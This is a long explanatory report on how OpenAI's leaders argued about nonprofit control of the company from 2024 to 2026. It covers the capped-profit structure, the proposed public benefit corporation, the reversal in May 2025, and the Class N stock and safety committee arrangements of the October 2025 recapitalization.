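# OpenAI's leaders on nonprofit control: the case they made from 2024 to 2026

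## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the December 2024 plan to change it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit subsidiary under that nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, a post in which its board proposed that a reorganized company run the business while the nonprofit held shares and did charitable work.

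The dispute that followed was over nonprofit control, meaning the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors and to veto certain decisions. Control is separate from the size of a financial stake, so a charity can direct a company even if it owns very little of it, and may have no say despite owning a large block of shares.

Control matters more here than in most companies because of what OpenAI's leaders expect to build. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI warned that a superintelligent AGI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world". Somebody would have to decide whether such a system is safe to release, perhaps with a great deal of money at stake. The directors of a charity owe their duty to its purpose, while the directors of an ordinary business answer to its shareholders. The difference may not matter much for most decisions,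 but it does when the cautious choice is the more expensive one. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### The capped-profit structure of 2019

In its first years, OpenAI relied on $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that better AI required more computing power than donors would pay for, and they estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Their solution was a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP. "No pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance," OpenAI (2019) wrote in announcing it.

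OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit managed the business as general partner, and investors and employees contributed money or work as limited partners in return for a share of the proceeds. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the company, and investing in the company did not come with a seat on that board.

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. Keeping that promise could wipe out an investment, which is presumably why the paperwork opened with a warning in large purple boxes. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership,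 and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example at the time of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after producing $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and OpenAI expected the multiple to fall as the risk did. Under a later rule change, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If that increase compounds, the cap doubles in about four years. The nonprofit's share could still be enormous, since OpenAI said it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its backers and staff.

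The investors' deal did not cover AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it, and Microsoft, the largest backer, held a licence only to "pre-AGI" technology. The boundary may have been partly financial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), The Information reported in December 2024 that the Microsoft contract also tied AGI to a profit target of at least $100 billion in investor returns.

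### Altman's defence of the structure

Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, argued for nonprofit control for years. Former employees, law professors and AI researchers gathered many of his statements in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In 2017, before the for-profit existed, Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". After the 2019 change, he told an interviewer that a successful AGI developer might capture all future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

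According to the February 2023 essay, the caps ruled out an unlimited payoff and so gave the company less reason to deploy "something potentially catastrophically dangerous". If the company was still tempted to do so, the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and, if safety required it, cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders.

Altman made the same case to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. In written testimony, he said OpenAI's unusual structure ensured that it "remains focused" on its long-term mission. He wrote that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit, that the nonprofit's directors had to further the mission, and that its principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that most directors were independent and held no equity, that binding commitments capped profits, and that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit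 to govern". The next month he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," a remark that Guest and Meaker (2023) later recalled in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

The board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, citing a lack of "consistent candor", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff secured his reinstatement within days. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* took this as a sign that the company may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments.

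### What the board proposed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of a restructuring reached her. The December post gave the first full public account of the plan. The board planned to turn the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control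 Transaction* (2026).

The statute gives them wide discretion in striking that balance. A decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the stated benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance, although in a listed company $2 million worth of stock is enough. OpenAI was unlisted, and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts its valuation in October 2024 at $157 billion, so plaintiffs would have needed about $3.1 billion worth of stock between them.

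In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed how wide this latitude is in a case about MPower Financing, a student lender whose board had approved a deal that raised two creditors' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. The court held that PBC directors approving a change of control need not maximize stockholder value, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) reported. A PBC's board may thus put its mission ahead of returns, but it also runs little legal risk if it puts returns first. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who signed the open letter, pointed out on 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that there is no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce a PBC's public benefit.

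### The board's four arguments

The board first argued that OpenAI needed far more money than the $10 billion it had estimated in 2019. It said the hundreds of billions that large companies were now investing in AI showed "what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". This argument assumes that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier itself. The Charter partly supports this assumption, since it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. But the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The open letter relied heavily on this point, arguing that OpenAI had accepted from the start that its nonprofit structure could mean losing ground to competitors.

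The board next argued that backers at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors in the old company had a right to profits up to a negotiated limit, whereas ordinary shares have no such limit. In an April 2025 filing in the lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that investors in recent rounds had insisted on conditions in case the company failed to "simplify its capital structure". Under these conditions, some could escape funding commitments and others could take their money back with interest. The lawyers also argued that the structure affected recruitment, because every significant competitor could offer staff conventional equity. This is the best-supported part of the case, though the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wanted the change.

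The board then argued that under the existing structure it could not "directly consider the interests" of its financiers. As the open letter's signatories replied, the board could already consider those interests indirectly, whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose, but it could not favour investors at the expense of that purpose. Investors had agreed in 2019 that the purpose came first, and Altman had presented this to the Senate as a safeguard.

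Finally, the board wrote that the structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit". Under the plan, the board said, the nonprofit would become "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", with shares in the PBC at a value set by independent financial advisers. The first claim is weak, because OpenAI itself reported in 2019 that the nonprofit ran educational programmes and hosted policy initiatives, and nothing in the structure forbade it to hire staff or make grants. The nonprofit also already owned a valuable claim on future profits, which the plan would exchange for stock. The board did not name a price for the nonprofit's control of the company. Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation used.

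The board's post implied that the nonprofit would lose control but did not say so outright. It described the for-profit in 2019 as "controlled by the non-profit", but said that in the future the PBC "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit will hire "a leadership team and staff" for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would keep whatever votes its shares carried, which the board did not specify. Jennings's office wrote explicitly in October 2025 that the original proposal would have taken away the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business.

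### Did raising capital require giving up control?

OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether raising that capital required changing the nonprofit's control, because the profit caps and the nonprofit's authority were separate terms, and an investor could reject one and accept the other.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the profit caps. Investors who demand a simpler capital structure are asking about claims on profits, and ordinary stock would meet that demand regardless of who appoints the board. The open letter's signatories noted that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure meant removing nonprofit control.

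A stronger version of the company's argument is that someone investing billions of dollars might reasonably fear a board that can cancel equity obligations on safety grounds or dismiss the chief executive overnight, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. If investors offer less because of that risk, nonprofit control also reduces the capital the company can raise. The board's remark about financiers' interests comes close to this reasoning, but the board did not develop it, and its history of the company omits the dismissal.

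OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against even the stronger version. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, under a revised plan that still removed the caps. The company now credits the finished arrangement, on its *Our structure* page, with enabling it to raise capital. Removing the caps therefore seems to have been enough. But the nonprofit's control is narrower than it was in 2019, and investors may have valued that change.

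Ending the profit caps was itself a large concession. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that if AGI produced trillions of dollars in profit, an uncapped company would have no legal obligation to share it beyond its taxes and the nonprofit's stake.

### First reactions

Two former OpenAI executives objected within a day. Miles Brundage, who had led its AI policy work, saw "red flags" in the governance, starting with how the parties would divide voting rights. He also worried that having a rich but separate nonprofit would let the PBC become a "normal company", when the mission ought to guide everyday product decisions such as pricing and safety measures. Jan Leike, who had left for rival Anthropic in May 2024 after criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, objected that the nonprofit's planned charitable work in health care, education and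 science was far less ambitious than ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. "The nonprofit needs to uphold the OpenAI mission!" he wrote. Leike wanted it to support AI governance, safety and alignment research, and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs.

The post contains an answer to both. The mission would become the PBC's stated public benefit, so the people making product decisions would be bound to consider it, and each arm would "do its part". The board also described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". By that reading, better health care and schooling count as progress towards it. But the mission would no longer come first, as it did under the 2019 contracts, because a PBC's directors would have to balance it with two other interests. The board did not address Brundage's question about voting rights.

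On December 29 Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Musk's request that a federal court block the restructuring. It argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over a technology that OpenAI expected to transform society. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Encode (2024) that the board was giving up the ability to prevent OpenAI "from exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it the nonprofit's reason for existing. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, objected that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit and wanted to drop its promises when they became inconvenient.

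In the following months, OpenAI usually replied as it did to Fortune (2025): "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." The company added that Anthropic and xAI, Musk's own AI company, were also PBCs. The critics had predicted that the nonprofit would lose its authority over the business, not that it would disappear. The open letter's signatories held that OpenAI had bound itself to a higher standard in its articles of incorporation and had benefited from doing so. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

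## May 2025: the decision to keep the nonprofit in control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI's board abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business but kept its plan to end the profit caps. The decision followed months of pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, charities, unions, former employees, academics, and Elon Musk. Some wanted the nonprofit to keep control, while others wanted OpenAI to pay a proper price for that control, preferably to a different charity.

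### What control was worth

OpenAI needed the approval of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Fortune. On December 6, 2024, three weeks before the board published its plan, Bonta's office asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. The office noted that OpenAI's articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Later that month, Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit about her own review, Business Standard reported.

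A charity that gives up control of a company should get something in return. Buyers usually pay more for a controlling stake than for the same shares without control, and this difference is called a control premium. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that OpenAI's control premium was at least $30 billion. He wanted it to go to a nonprofit entirely separate from OpenAI. The Markup traced the idea to Blue Cross of California, which moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

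On February 10, 2025, a consortium led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Altman answered "no thank you", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control*. The offer was more than three times the roughly $30 billion at which press reports had valued the nonprofit's proposed stake. If the board gave up control for the lower figure, it would have to explain to two attorneys general why a charity had turned down the higher one.

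It might have had a good explanation. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers called Musk's offer a "sham bid" by a competitor and cited a report that his own lawyers had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Bonta's office was also wary of Musk and declined in April to join his lawsuit, saying that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

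Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, had also chaired Twitter's board when Musk made his hostile bid for that company in 2022. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the offer for OpenAI had surprised him. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reported his explanation that for-profit investors were proposing to acquire a nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit". His point about Musk's motives is fair, but it does not settle what control was worth. A hostile bidder's price is weak evidence of value, though the December plan had put no price on control.

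A week after the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which can help fend off a takeover. Not for Private Gain drew attention to this report in May. If the report is right, OpenAI's leaders were considering a form of continued nonprofit control in February, for a reason they did not give when they announced the decision.

### The April petition and the open letter

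On April 9 a coalition of about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta to take legal action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners included large foundations and unions. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits.

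They did not want the existing board to stay in charge. They thought it had shown that it could not exercise control against investors' wishes when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. They also cited a California case in which a court held that a charity could not use a hospital's assets to fund medical clinics, because charitable assets must serve the particular purpose donors gave them for. Under that rule, the grants for health care and education in OpenAI's December plan would be a poor substitute for work on safe AGI, however useful they were.

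Within a week OpenAI named a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. Its members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, which had signed the petition.

In an open letter dated April 17, a different group, Not for Private Gain, proposed a different remedy, which was to keep the nonprofit in control. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued, as Encode had in December, that no price could make up for losing control, because money could no longer buy the same influence over AGI. The letter compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good works.

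Besides nonprofit control, the signatories wanted to keep the profit caps, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival, and a duty, enforceable by the attorneys general, to put the mission first. OpenAI, which was still defending its December plan, replied that "as the for-profit succeeds and grows, so too does the nonprofit", according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat.

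### The May 5 announcement

The board reversed its position less than two weeks later. Taylor wrote that it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Altman gave the same reason in a letter to employees, which OpenAI published alongside Taylor's statement. He also wrote that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and that a nonprofit controlled it now, and added, "That will not change." This appeal to continuity is weak, because the board had been planning to change exactly that.

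Bonta later described the process in firmer terms, saying in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated both the original and the revised plan, held "extensive negotiations" and "secured concessions". His account covers the months up to October, but it suggests that the board was dealing with officials who could block its plan as well as listening to advice.

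Altman argued for the new equity structure at much greater length. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to make its services available to all of humanity, which "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually require trillions. He said people already wanted more AI than the company could supply, so it had to limit usage. Altman now stressed the cost of serving everyone, rather than the cost of staying at the frontier, which the board had stressed in December. He also presented ChatGPT as one of the most direct ways to fulfill the mission.

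He also gave a new reason for dropping the profit caps. They "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", he wrote, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He did not explain why. If he meant that competition would hold profits down, the caps would rarely apply, and keeping them would cost investors little. The better argument is that caps make it harder to raise money when investors can buy uncapped shares in a rival. But OpenAI might still pull far ahead of its rivals, and its shareholders would then keep gains that the caps had reserved for the nonprofit.

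Altman's letter contains very little argument for nonprofit control. He and OpenAI had defended it as a safeguard in 2023, but he does not do so in the 2025 letter. The passage on safety covers alignment research, transparency about how models should behave, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A company could do all of this regardless of who appointed its board. Altman presents the nonprofit mainly as a large shareholder that will spend its growing wealth on health, education, public services and science.

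One passage even weakens the case for nonprofit control. Altman recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought AI should be "in the hands of a few trusted people", and he contrasted this with "democratic AI", which would put powerful tools in everyone's hands. A nonprofit board with the final say over an AGI company is also a small group of trusted people. Nonprofit control is compatible with democratic AI if the board's job is to keep access wide, but Altman did not say this. Most of what he wrote would equally support a PBC with no nonprofit above it.

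### What Taylor and Altman told reporters

On a call with journalists the same day, Taylor said the new arrangement would be "extremely close" to the existing one. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be its own board members at first. He declined to say how large a stake the nonprofit would have, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025).

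His description fits the power to appoint directors but not the financial terms, since Altman confirmed on the call that OpenAI would remove its profit caps. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), Weissman accepted that the plan mostly preserved the status quo and objected because he thought the status quo had failed the mission.

Reuters reported that Altman called the plan a compromise that worked well enough for investors that they were "happy to continue to fund us". He conceded that nonprofit control might limit how much OpenAI could raise, since raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but said the new structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". He said that if investors did not care about the mission, he was "happy not to have their money".

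At the time, outsiders had little besides his word for that. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, depended on a restructuring by the end of the year. Altman said the money would still come, but SoftBank did not respond to questions and Microsoft was still negotiating. In *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, Oreskovic (2025) asked whether the nonprofit would hold special votes or whether new investors could gradually dilute its control.

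Altman also told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, which Oreskovic plainly did not believe. The lawsuit may have mattered little, but the bid is harder to dismiss as a factor, given the February report about takeover defences and the way OpenAI's lawyers used the decision ten days later.

### The lawyers' letter of May 15

OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the April petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, the fullest statement of the company's case from that spring. They began with competition, noting that Google had committed $75 billion to AI and that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year. If OpenAI could not keep up, they argued, a few companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. They said many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary equity,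 and those who did invest had attached conditions. The lawyers named no investors and gave no sums, and their complaint was again about the form of the equity.

The letter was much more specific than the announcement about what control would mean. The nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company. The appointment power largely answers Oreskovic's question about dilution, because it does not depend on how many shares the nonprofit owns.

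OpenAI's lawyers then described a practical benefit of control, which Altman had not done. They wrote that keeping the PBC under the nonprofit's direction would ensure that charitable funding was "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". This is plausible, since a company is less likely to neglect a charity that can dismiss its directors. But the argument is about funding charity and has little bearing on whether the company releases a dangerous system.

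The lawyers quoted former employees who had supported Musk's lawsuit and who described nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard" and as critical to attracting staff. A month earlier, OpenAI had told the court that its structure made recruitment harder. Both claims could be true if employees liked the nonprofit's oversight but disliked the capped equity, which would be another reason to change the equity and keep the oversight.

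The lawyers cited Mozilla as a precedent. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation controls the for-profit Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox browser and has done business with Google and Yahoo. The example supports the lawyers' point that a charity can pursue its mission through a company without losing its tax exemption. It is less helpful on the harder question of the conflict between investors' returns and the mission, which OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to manage. In the letter, Google and Yahoo are Mozilla's commercial partners, whereas OpenAI's investors expected a share of its profits.

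The decision to keep control also helped OpenAI legally. The lawyers argued that if control was not changing hands, there was no conversion, the health-care precedents did not apply and Musk's bid "would have no relevance". The board would not have to put a price on control it was no longer giving up, but it would still have to value the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps.

The lawyers were less fair to the petitioners, whom they accused of "factual misconceptions" for saying that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control. That was a reasonable account of the plan when the petitioners wrote it, before the board changed the plan.

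### Choosing directors and binding them to the mission

Four signatories of the open letter and one new co-author sent the attorneys general a follow-up in May. They welcomed the announcement as a possible "step in the right direction", assumed the nonprofit would have voting control of the PBC's board, and asked what the nonprofit could do with that control. Their main point was that the nonprofit's power to choose directors does not oblige those directors to put the mission first.

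Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business, and the operating agreement, the contract that governed the for-profit, put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against two other interests, as OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged. They have that duty whether the nonprofit or an investor picks them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favoured profit, but Not for Private Gain argued that their replacements would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice.

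The change would also weaken public oversight. The attorneys general can enforce the duties of a charity's board, but they have no direct authority over a PBC board that chooses profit over its stated purpose. If the nonprofit's directors lacked the power to correct that choice, the attorneys general could not make them do so.

The signatories were right about what the law requires, though they probably overstated how far it would push directors towards profit. PBC directors have wide discretion to put safety ahead of revenue. The nonprofit could look for directors inclined to do that, and under the terms in the May 15 letter it could replace any who disappointed it. As a large shareholder, it could probably also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and the mission, although a court would not make them put the mission first.

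Much would therefore depend on whom the nonprofit chose as the PBC's directors, and Taylor had said it would probably choose its own. The same people would then have to put the mission first at the charity but balance it with shareholders' interests at the PBC, and they would be unlikely to remove themselves for getting that balance wrong. Axios wrote that a repeat of November 2023 was possible in theory but "extremely unlikely" in practice, because Altman now had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board.

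The follow-up proposed a remedy that would still let OpenAI simplify its capital structure. The PBC's certificate of incorporation would state that directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. The nonprofit would get the power to dismiss executives as well as directors, or OpenAI would create another independent means of enforcement. OpenAI's lawyers offered no such duty in their May 15 letter. In October 2025 Jennings secured a narrower one, which puts public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

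## October 2025: what the recapitalization gave the nonprofit

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor had made much of the case for the deal seven weeks earlier in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), where he wrote that the nonprofit would both control the company and "share directly in its success" through a stake worth more than $100 billion.

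*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), published on the day of the closing, put the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation's shares would gain value as the company grew, he wrote, and would fund its philanthropy. The Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from AI's risks. He also claimed that the deal preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

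### Class N stock

The Foundation's control comes from Class N common stock, which only it holds, rather than from its 26% of the company's shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), agreed between OpenAI and Rob Bonta's office and dated the day before the closing, sets out the stock's powers. OpenAI made similar commitments to Delaware. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

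*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites the company's certificate of incorporation in reporting that one Class N share is enough for a majority of the votes in director elections. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. Bracy (2026) raised this point as a question for securities regulators in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

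The memorandum gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Some early accounts missed this, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the certificate, other shareholders can also remove directors if the holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, or two people on a board of seven or eight.

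Not for Private Gain warned in November 2025 that investors might use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think it has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately replace anyone the investors remove. The ownership figures support their view. Microsoft has about 27% of the company, which is more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes are proportional to shares, no removal can succeed without Microsoft's support.

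Bylaws adopted in October 2025 made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The source is *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), a short newsletter item on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness. The Foundation could still force a dismissal by replacing directors who refused, though at first all of those directors also sat on the Foundation's board.

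OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated mission or amend its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, other shares that carry a vote on directors
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that does particular harm to the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect the Foundation's position, but they do not let it run the business, which the nonprofit could do before. The Foundation has no veto over budgets, prices or lobbying unless they raise a safety or security issue. Not for Private Gain called this "a significant downgrade" but also a large improvement on the December 2024 plan.

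The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or the move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not let him veto it, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

### Decisions about safety and security

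On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule replaces the balancing duty that a PBC's directors usually have. The certificate also protects directors who follow it from liability, so a shareholder would have little hope of winning a lawsuit over an expensive delay. Taylor had made a weaker promise in September, when he wrote that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

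The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to have a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

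How much the committee can control depends on what counts as "safety and security". A board resolution from September 2024 and the contract partly define the phrase, but OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, expected OpenAI to treat most business decisions as outside the definition, including pricing, partnerships and release timing. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think safety issues arise in so many AI projects that the committee may have a veto over "a wide swath" of the company's decisions.

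The wording favours Fried and Reiter on releases. The committee's authority expressly covers "model development and deployment", and the mission-only rule applies to everything its members decide as a committee. If the committee had taken up a model's release date, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the date was purely commercial. Their case is much less certain on pricing and partnerships.

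### The same people on both boards

At the closing, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their two sets of duties.

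In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was less critical. He thought the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee but said its value would depend on who the members were and how active they were.

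Not for Private Gain argued that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep track of which duty applied at a given moment. Some overlap is defensible, since a separate charity board might not know what the company was doing. But Kolter gets that information as an observer, without taking on a second set of duties, and OpenAI could have arranged the same for other charity directors.

The memorandum also requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Obsolete cited watchdogs' findings that Taylor and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could profit from its work. Together with Altman, those three made up half of the company's eight directors at the time, so if the three were not independent, the board lacked the required majority.

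Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory". In the group's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had controlled the company since November 2023, and he cited the release of the Sora 2 video generator, which he considered rushed. His claim is too strong now that Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, though Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why.

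Weissman also argued that the Foundation's power would do harm even if it went unused, as he expected it to, and this argument is harder to answer. Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace a board that serves them badly, but OpenAI Group's shareholders will always rank below the Foundation. If the Foundation always sides with management, management answers to nobody. During Musk's bid, Fortune (2025) had described the same effect as an advantage for OpenAI, writing that keeping some of the nonprofit's powers might help the board "overrule other investors". Weissman wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets, including the value of its control, to new charities.

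### What the 26% stake replaced

The nonprofit's 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Much of the increase from the $30 billion reported in January came from the company's higher valuation. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, or about $235 billion.

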